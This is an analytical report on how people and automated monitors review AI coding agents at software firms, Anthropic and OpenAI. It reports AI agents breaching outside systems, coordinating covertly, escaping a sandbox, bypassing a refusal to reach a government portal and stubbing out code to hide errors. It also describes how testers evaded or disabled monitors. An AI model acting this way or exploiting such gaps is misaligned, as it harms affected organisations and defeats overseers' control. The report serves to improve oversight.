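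Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it found that people miss most dangerous commands. The recommendation makes more sense if a developer who faces one important decision a day, on a system that matters to the firm, reviews better than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. The 39% rejection rate for plans mildly supports this idea. Skill loss is the main threat to the developer's advantage, because a developer who leaves routine commands to the monitor gets less practice for the decisions that remain.

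### Auto mode as the default

Auto mode became the default on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. Large organisations and customers who use Claude through cloud providers still had to switch it on. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It also said it would email administrators of large organisations before changing the default for them.

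By 24 November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider, from Claude Code version 2.1.283 onwards. Sessions start in Manual mode instead if the organisation has the configuration for American health-privacy law or if auto mode does not support the model. Automated runs with no person present also start in Manual mode. During these runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can switch auto mode off, and users who had already chosen another mode generally keep it.

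Even in Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command now usually includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Anthropic's employees work in auto mode by default, and the company separately monitors the agents they run. Their experience suggests that agents still wait for people after routine prompts are removed. A study of Anthropic's staff that Inc. Russia summarised in October found that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human reply. The study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half of the working day just to read everything their agents produce.

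## Human review of code written by agents

Most software firms had people review code long before they used agents. A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits a separate copy and then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks for corrections if necessary and approves the request. When an agent writes the code, one pull request may contain the results of hundreds of actions. The reviewer sees the finished code but not the commands that permission prompts cover.

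Human review was practical when people wrote the code because reading it was faster than writing it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) attributes this to luck: a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. Suppose a careful reader reviews 400 lines an hour, a round figure for illustration. If a developer takes a day to write 200 lines, a colleague's half-hour review adds about 6% to the working time. If an agent writes the same 200 lines in three minutes, the review takes up nearly all of the total time.

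*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes review capacity in large organisations as already scarce before agents began writing code. Another purpose of review is to teach colleagues how the whole system works as they read each other's changes.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records that the company shared with university researchers, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled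 about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

The researchers used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a new policy led everyone to open 10% more pull requests, for example, only an increase beyond 10% would count as an effect of AI. Their preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the usage level of April 2026. The rest of the 2.09 reflects company-wide trends that the researchers could not attribute to AI with this method. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and two stricter versions of the comparison gave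 much smaller effects.

The figures on review are simpler. They are trends at one company, with no comparison group.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

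The load per reviewer therefore doubled. By these figures, the number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but if every change had still received the same attention, twice the load would probably have led to more comments.

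Review also became slower. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, delays peaked and then fell back because fewer changes went through the slow queue. Late in the period, the company began to let AI review and automatic approval handle some changes.

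Human review of all the code would have been possible but expensive. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reading every changed line once would have taken 13 hours per developer per month before the mandate and 31 hours in April 2026, or 8% and 20% of a 160-hour month. These figures probably overstate the time needed, because some changed lines are deletions or belong to machine-generated files. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 31 hours would cost about $3,100 per developer, compared with the $856 a month that the company spent per developer on Claude Code. The mandate also counted merged pull requests, and reading a colleague's code does not add to a developer's own count.

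Other organisations show a similar, though less even, decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use, so the code that people write may also get less attention if agents fill the review queue.

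### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%. This is weak evidence, because the people and programs deciding what to merge had changed. Better evidence comes from *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. They made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end than at the start.

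This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse. If agents had made many changes that visibly broke the product, engineers would have reverted more of them. But engineers revert a change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and finds it easier to undo than to repair. A security hole that nobody has exploited does not lead to a revert, and neither does code that works but will be hard to modify in two years.

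The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times at the usage level of April 2026, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones that agents had introduced. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the code 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. This check is coarse because the data did not link fixes to the changes that had made them necessary.

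The revert rate also doesn't measure how good the reviewers were. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so that little was lost when they read less. Planting canaries (deliberate faults) in pull requests would help to distinguish these explanations. According to He and colleagues, researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI code reviewers.

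### Code written and software released

If review is a bottleneck, agents should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They measured coding activity mainly by *commits*, which are saved bundles of related changes. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work under the developer's supervision and 180% with agents that work alone. Releases, the packaged versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

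The 180% figure includes agents that work alone, but the 30% figure excludes them because the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. The fair comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap. The effect of supervised agents, measured separately, shows where the gain shrinks.

| Stage | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
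| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as human review. How much of a gain gets through depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of that effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. With that value, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A and nothing else changes, the next stage grows by a factor of

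(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage depends on the one before. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do part of the work.

Human review is a possible but unproven cause of this pattern. The researchers describe the pattern as consistent with human bottlenecks, but their model assumes the need for human review, and their estimates measure output rather than reviewers' hours. Agents may write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the first row of the table. Developers may also need time to decide what is worth releasing. In four large app stores, new apps became more common but total use of new apps did not rise, so there may have been little demand for some of the extra software anyway.

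Most of the drop in the gain also happens before a colleague sees the code, with the gain falling from 741% to 65% by the time the developer opens a pull request. Colleagues' review can directly explain only some of the remaining drop, from 65% to 20%, although developers' own checking may have contributed to the earlier one. A firm can also ease the bottleneck by reviewing less, as the customer-support company did.

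### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used Claude agents to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published that July, reports that up to 64 agents at a time, working under one engineer, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

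At 400 lines an hour, one careful reading of 535,496 lines takes about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. The Rust version was longer, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read. Anthropic would have needed 29 full-time reviewers to finish within the same 11 days. At $100 an hour, they would have cost about $252,000, more than the computing. At a hasty 1,000 lines an hour, Anthropic would still have needed 12 reviewers.

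Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. He merged the port only after the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and after confirming that the agents had not skipped tests.

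AI reviewers did most of the reading. For each batch of changes, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled without errors but released a block of memory immediately after handing it to another library to close later. The library would have used the memory after its release and then tried to release it again.

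Sumner himself read selectively. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the port he read the agents' outputs, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared what he calls "a lot of the code" with the original. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. At one point, agents were getting rid of error messages by replacing functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

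By July, users and developers had found 19 *regressions*, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Claude Code had switched to the port in June. Willison (2026), a programmer and software blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. This confirms that people were using the port, but it doesn't rule out further faults.

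Human readers might have caught some of the 19 faults and missed others. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a safety check also added a file to a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the released version, so that version never added the file. A person comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed this. Another fault would have been easier to spot because a comment marked it. An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used a much larger number, and the comment beside it said it was a stand-in. Bun could then handle about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A person who read the comment would probably have questioned the value. The fault got through even though two AI reviewers were supposed to have checked every line.

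The port is about the most favourable case for skipping line-by-line reading. The old program defined the correct behaviour for almost every input, and people had spent years building tests for it. A new feature has neither advantage. Sumner also works for the company that sells the agents, and the count includes only faults that someone noticed within two months.

### Measuring the defects that get through

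Some measurements from 2026 are more worrying than the flat revert rate. Osmani summarises data that Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, published in March on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243%, median review duration rose more than fivefold, and merges with no review rose by 31%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better than others.

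These figures are hard to reconcile with those of He and colleagues, but they don't strictly conflict, because a team can fix the fault behind an incident without reverting the change that caused it. The customer-support company was also well funded and enthusiastic about AI, and may have managed the transition better than most. Other things may have changed at the Faros teams as they adopted AI, and Osmani warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the problem. The rise in defects is less certain than the fall in review, which appears in several independent datasets.

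CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 that people wrote alone, and reported about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in the AI-assisted ones. These issues were in the code as submitted, and reviewers would catch some of them. If reviewers catch the same share as before, about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request will get past them. Neither company's figures, as Osmani reports them, include the share that reviewers catch.

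### Making each hour of review go further

Firms can argue that hours of reading are the wrong measure, because tests and AI reviewers let a person review more code per hour. The cost of tests is also mostly fixed, apart from computing and upkeep. Osmani, who is enthusiastic about agents, has them sort incoming pull requests to his own projects before he looks at them. If an AI reviewer could safely clear four out of five pull requests, a person could spend five times as long on each of the rest. This is escalation applied to code, so it depends on the AI reviewer correctly choosing which pull requests to send to a person.

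Tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to check. An agent that misunderstands a task can write faulty code and a test that the code passes. Bun largely avoided this because its tests existed before the port. A team that lets agents write both the code and the tests lacks that protection, unless a person at least reads the tests.

Another good reply is that much code never needed line-by-line reading. Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on how much harm a failure could do, how long the code will be in use and how many people have to understand it. A prototype for a dozen users can do without a reviewer, but a change to a payment system that a bank will run for ten years needs one. This seems right, and it means that a fall in human review from 89% to 68% is a failure only if the company stopped reading changes that needed review.

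Osmani interprets the Faros data as showing that reviewers fell behind and merging unread code became normal, without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. He and his colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. These steps take little work compared with reading everything, but a firm that measures its engineers only by merged pull requests has little reason to take them.

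Tests and AI reviewers do not replace what people learn by reading code. Sumner could judge a million lines from samples partly because he had written the first version of Bun himself and the port kept its structure, so anyone who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust. A team that merges agents' code for several years without reading it may have nobody left who can do the same.

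## Human review of agents' flagged actions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own agents to write code, run experiments and help build new models. These agents can reach important internal systems, and they act too often for employees to approve each step. Both companies therefore use automated monitors to check the agents' work, and people review the few cases that seem most serious.

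### How a case reaches a person

Suppose an agent repairing a slow database tries to copy customer records to an outside server. An *online monitor* checks the action before it runs and can block it. If the action goes through, an *offline monitor* may later check the transcript of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. By then the customer records have left the company, but the offline monitor can check the whole session, so it may detect a pattern that no single action reveals.

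If the offline monitor flags the transcript, further automated review can discard it or pass it on. A person who receives the case judges whether the activity is concerning and decides how to respond, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

In June 2026, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* described the monitoring of internal coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI as offline. The article summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who point out that a risk score can arrive after a colleague has reviewed or merged the agent's code. By August, Anthropic was also running an online monitor on its most-used internal platform.

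### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the oversight measures are how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes, and how often monitors flag something.

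Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives most of Anthropic's own numbers, and Business Today adds the share of transcripts flagged.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents working at any one time | About 30,000 |
| Decisions the online monitor checked in August | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions it blocked | 1 in 47,000, or about 21,000 in August |
| Transcripts the offline monitor flagged for more automated review | 1 to 2 per 1,000, or about 100,000 a week |
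| Cases sent to people | About 50 a week |

A billion decisions a month is about 1,075 a day for each of the 30,000 agents, or one every 80 seconds. That is more than five times the 200 actions a day assumed in the labour formula's example.

People read about 50 cases a week, or about 220 in August, which is roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. They see a larger share of decisions than this ratio suggests, because one case can contain many. If a typical case contained 1,000 decisions, reviewers would see about one decision in 4,500. The ratio is also rough because the offline monitor may cover more than this one platform. It flags 100,000 transcripts a week, at a rate of one or two per 1,000, which implies that it covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If those all came from the same agents, each would contain only two to five decisions.

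Having people approve every decision would have been impractical. At 10 seconds each, a billion approvals take 2.8 million hours, which is a month's work for about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia. The reviewers would cost $56 million a month at $20 an hour, or $278 million at $100 an hour, which is closer to what people able to judge this work would earn.

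Reading 50 cases a week takes very little labor by comparison. Even at two hours per case, it is 100 hours of work a week, or two and a half full-time reviewers.

Anthropic could pay for much more human review than that with far fewer than 17,000 people. Spending five minutes on each of August's 21,000 blocked decisions would have taken 11 full-time reviewers. Spending five minutes on every flagged transcript would take about 208, who would cost roughly $43 million a year at $100 an hour. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Over those five years, the 208 reviewers would cost less than a quarter of Anthropic's share.

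The extra reading may not be worth it. Most of the 100,000 transcripts are probably harmless, which invites approval fatigue. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes this problem in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. A reviewer with 50 serious cases a week can study each one properly. Escalation protects reviewers from approval fatigue, but it makes them rely on whatever selected those 50 cases.

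The monitors also cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, can add more than 20% to the cost of running it. At 20%, an action that uses two cents of computing would cost another 0.4 cents, or $4 million for a billion actions. This is far cheaper than human review, but it is twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

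### The missing miss rate

These figures omit the share of harmful actions that the monitors let through, which matters most for safety. One would expect a block rate of 1 in 47,000 from a good monitor watching well-behaved agents, but a lenient monitor watching badly behaved agents could produce the same rate.

Auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for customers, let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment. If the internal monitor had the same miss rate and all 21,000 of its blocks were correct, about 2,600 harmful actions would have got past it in August. If half of the blocks were false alarms, the number would be about 1,300. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether either estimate is close.

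The internal monitor's block rate is also puzzlingly low. In March, auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic employees' agents. At that rate, a billion harmless decisions would produce four million mistaken blocks, nearly 190 times the internal monitor's total. The internal monitor may be much more accurate, check for a narrower range of dangers, or count many trivial steps as decisions. It may also have a higher threshold for blocking, in which case it probably misses more dangerous actions.

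The offline monitors miss some behaviour because it occurs in traffic they don't check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by rud.is on the company's assessment of the dangers from its models, lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors check.

| Traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
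| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

When a monitor receives only an agent's output, the user's request has to be inferred, which makes it hard to tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. At a rate of 0.2%, a harmful action has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. These rates describe the company's offline checks in the summer and do not contradict its claim that the online monitor covers every action on the main platform, but they show that monitoring can differ considerably between agents.

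During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that these incidents occurred in traffic of which Anthropic sampled only 0.2%.

After coverage come several more chances to lose a case. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag *synthetic attacks*, which are transcripts that the company writes to resemble sabotage by an agent. Anthropic does not report how many of those transcripts then survive the later filters and reach a person. The share of harmful behaviour that the whole process finds is a product:

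share found = coverage × flag rate × share surviving later filters × share that reviewers recognise

As a hypothetical example, if monitors see 90% of harmful behaviour and flag 90% of what they see, later filters keep 80% of those cases, and reviewers recognise 80% of the cases they read, the company finds only 52% of the harmful behaviour. The 80% assumed for the filters is especially doubtful at Anthropic's volumes, because only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 goes to a person. No person will see a serious case that the automated ranking places 500th in its week.

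GovAI asks companies to publish each of these terms and the delay before detection. It also asks them to make synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do, since a high score on easy attacks is weak evidence that hard ones would be caught.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In March, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing part of it. According to Diario TI, he found that a simple change of settings made monitoring much less likely, that very basic manipulation fooled the monitors, and that a fault left calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts) unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the fault within 24 hours. In October METR reviewed the August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards, so its conclusion will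 be less reassuring as the models improve.

The monitors are also weaker models than the ones they monitor, and their rules can become outdated. According to Help Net Security, a new model behaves differently from its first day in use, while the monitor still applies rules written for the old one. Staff may also remove rules that have never caught anything, which is a sensible way to reduce false alarms but can let through an action that a removed rule would have caught.

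Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They could in principle measure and publish the miss rate. Tom's Guide reports that the first evaluator is Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and which is its partner in an existing joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it reviews. This seems right, at least for measuring a miss rate, which is easy to understate.

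### Employees who wait for agents, and agents who wait for employees

The 50 cases a week are only the formal part of human review at Anthropic. Employees spend much more time directing their own agents and checking the results.

*How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a study the company published in October 2026, describes this work. Its four authors are two Anthropic economists, an MIT professor and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. They used internal data and interviews with 17 employees, one of whom described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

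By August, agents were working about six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio was 19 to one in research organisations. An employee who only supervised would therefore have 10 minutes for each hour of agent work, and a researcher about three. Neither could follow the work step by step, and the researcher would have time only to read a summary and perhaps look at one chart.

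TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that the waiting time mentioned earlier, about 80% of session time, comes from this study and refers to interactive sessions. At that rate, a one-hour session consists of 12 minutes of work and 48 minutes of waiting. Instant replies from employees would cut the job to 12 minutes, so faster replies could make it at most five times as fast.

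This measures delay, not labour. The employee will spend some of the 48 minutes reading the agent's work, but some in meetings, at lunch or on another agent's request. A waiting agent costs very little because it uses hardly any computing. The 80% figure is more useful as a sign of the pressure on reviewers. The quickest way to shorten the wait is to approve without reading, and an employee with six agents in the queue has a strong reason to do so.

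The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. The category includes writing instructions as well as checking results, so it doesn't measure review alone, and it counts sessions rather than hours. The total number of sessions almost certainly grew too, so the amount of meta-work probably more than doubled.

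An earlier Anthropic study of its staff found that most employees felt able to "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude and actively supervised the rest. The models have improved since then, so employees may now be right to delegate more, but they may also be getting used to checks that rarely change anything. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia calls this a hidden risk of the technology.

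The way agents report their work can make this worse. Help Net Security explains that an agent that submits code for review also submits an account of what it did and why. Reviewers tend to accept the stated intention and check the code against it, so they may never ask whether the agent should have done the task that way. A reviewer with three minutes will rely on the agent's account even more.

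### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's published coverage looks better than Anthropic's sampling rates. According to Help Net Security's June article, a frontier reasoning model monitored about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and review followed about 30 minutes later.

The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. That is a hundred times the earlier figure of 0.1%, though the two figures may describe different periods. The testers also found that an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user, and that the software sending the requests could turn monitoring off. OpenAI says it has corrected most of these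 faults.

The first of those faults is especially awkward because it ties the delay to the agent's own behaviour. If the 30-minute delay starts only when the agent finishes, an agent that keeps working can go unreviewed for as long as it runs. Reviewers would check the longest sessions last, even though those give an agent the most time to do damage.

GovAI reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but the test leaves out misbehaviour that employees didn't notice, which is where a company most needs a monitor.

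On 29 October OpenAI described a larger system, which it had expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI sets out its four layers:

- Probes read the model's internal activity for signs of trouble.
- A second model reads the conversation and the agent's written reasoning.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened in a suspicious case.
- For sensitive work, OpenAI compares the result with network records.

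The last layer is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. An agent that edits its logs or gives a misleading explanation would also have to hide its connections from the network. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools, for models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

The weak point is getting alerts from the monitors to people. Outside the training of frontier models, alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. So even when automated monitoring is nearly complete, it can be a long time before anyone hears of a problem. For Codex, someone presumably has to check for problems themselves.

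A 40-hour work week covers 24% of the hours in which agents can act. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. At the pace of Anthropic's agents, one agent would make about 22 decisions during a 30-minute monitoring delay and about 2,800 during those 63 hours.

### The delay between an action and human notice

Several incidents from 2026 show how long the wait can be.

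| Incident | When the agents acted | When the company found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of data by an internal agent at Meta | March | The same day | 2 hours |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | June | August | 1–3 months |
| Escape from a test environment by a Claude model | January | August | 6–8 months |

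In the Meta case, which Srikumar and Nguyen mention, the agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours, so even a delay of that length can be too long. The other three delays are far longer than any review time that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

The Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

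OpenAI had records to review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agents had been sharing flaws for weeks beforehand. At 10 seconds per message, reading 70,000 would take one person about 194 hours, or 24 people one working day. This would have been a small job for OpenAI, but no one knew to start it.

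Coordination between agents would be hard to recognise with a monitor that reads one transcript at a time. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University interviewed for The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, says it may be visible only at the level of the group and lists it among four things that current monitoring tends to miss. The others are slow and persistent attempts, agents that edit their own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. Anthropic says its offline system also looks for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but it has not published what share of this behaviour the system catches.

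OpenAI says a replay of the incident showed that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests the records contained enough warning, and it is probably the best evidence that the new system is an improvement. But OpenAI built the current monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A replay of one known attack does not show how well they would detect a different one, or how many false alarms they would raise in an ordinary week.

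An alert also helps only if someone reads it. Saturday was 11 July 2026, and depending on the exact time of the breach, an alert 30 hours earlier could have arrived on a weekday morning, on Friday night or during the weekend. If OpenAI doesn't count cybersecurity evaluations as frontier training, nobody would have read a weekend alert until Monday, the last day of the attack.

OpenAI took longer to notice the Medicare case, which was much less dramatic. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to compile publicly available figures on medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Indian Express reports that since 23 September OpenAI has disclosed unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites, so the public found out several weeks after OpenAI did.

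Arora says the monitoring system should have noticed that the agent, after one refusal, tried to get the same data another way. He is surely right that this is a warning sign, but flagging every instance would be expensive. Agents constantly run into refusals in ordinary work, such as a locked file or an expired password, and finding another way is often what the user wants. A narrower rule might flag only repeated attempts on systems that belong to someone else. Even that rule requires the company to have written down what each agent may do, and Arora thinks many organisations have not.

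At Anthropic, a Claude model reached the open internet from a test environment in January. The company found out in August by searching 481 million transcripts, of which automated tools flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human review would have taken about 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic instead used its own models, along with tools for examining a model's internal workings.

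Searches like this are the strongest argument for keeping complete records even when reading them all would cost too much, because a company can search old transcripts again once it has a better monitor or a better idea of what to look for. But by then the harm has already happened, and the affected organisation may have gone months without knowing that it needed to change its passwords.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's search for further incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, and that the company has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. At $100 an hour, $500,000 would pay 625 people for an eight-hour day. OpenAI would have needed to do some of this search however well it had staffed its monitoring, because reviewers can act only on what the monitors flag.

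Round-the-clock cover for alerts is cheap by comparison. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or a little over four full-time employees, and costs about $880,000 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's search costs that much in less than two days. The person on duty would also need the authority to stop an agent at any hour. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no named person or team in the companies' public documents with the power to pause or restrict a model, although someone inside each company may well have it.

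## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars already keep staff on duty day and night to answer requests for help from the cars. A *robotaxi*, or driverless taxi, steers, brakes and plans its route by itself. When its software cannot interpret a situation with confidence, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a *remote assistant*, who views the scene through the car's cameras and replies with information or a suggested path. The car checks the suggestion against its surroundings and can reject it. Here the agent itself escalates to a human, without the separate monitor that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

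Remote assistants generally cannot drive the car, though Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Companies also say their vehicles stay safe even if an assistant does not answer promptly. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that an Aurora driverless truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to it.

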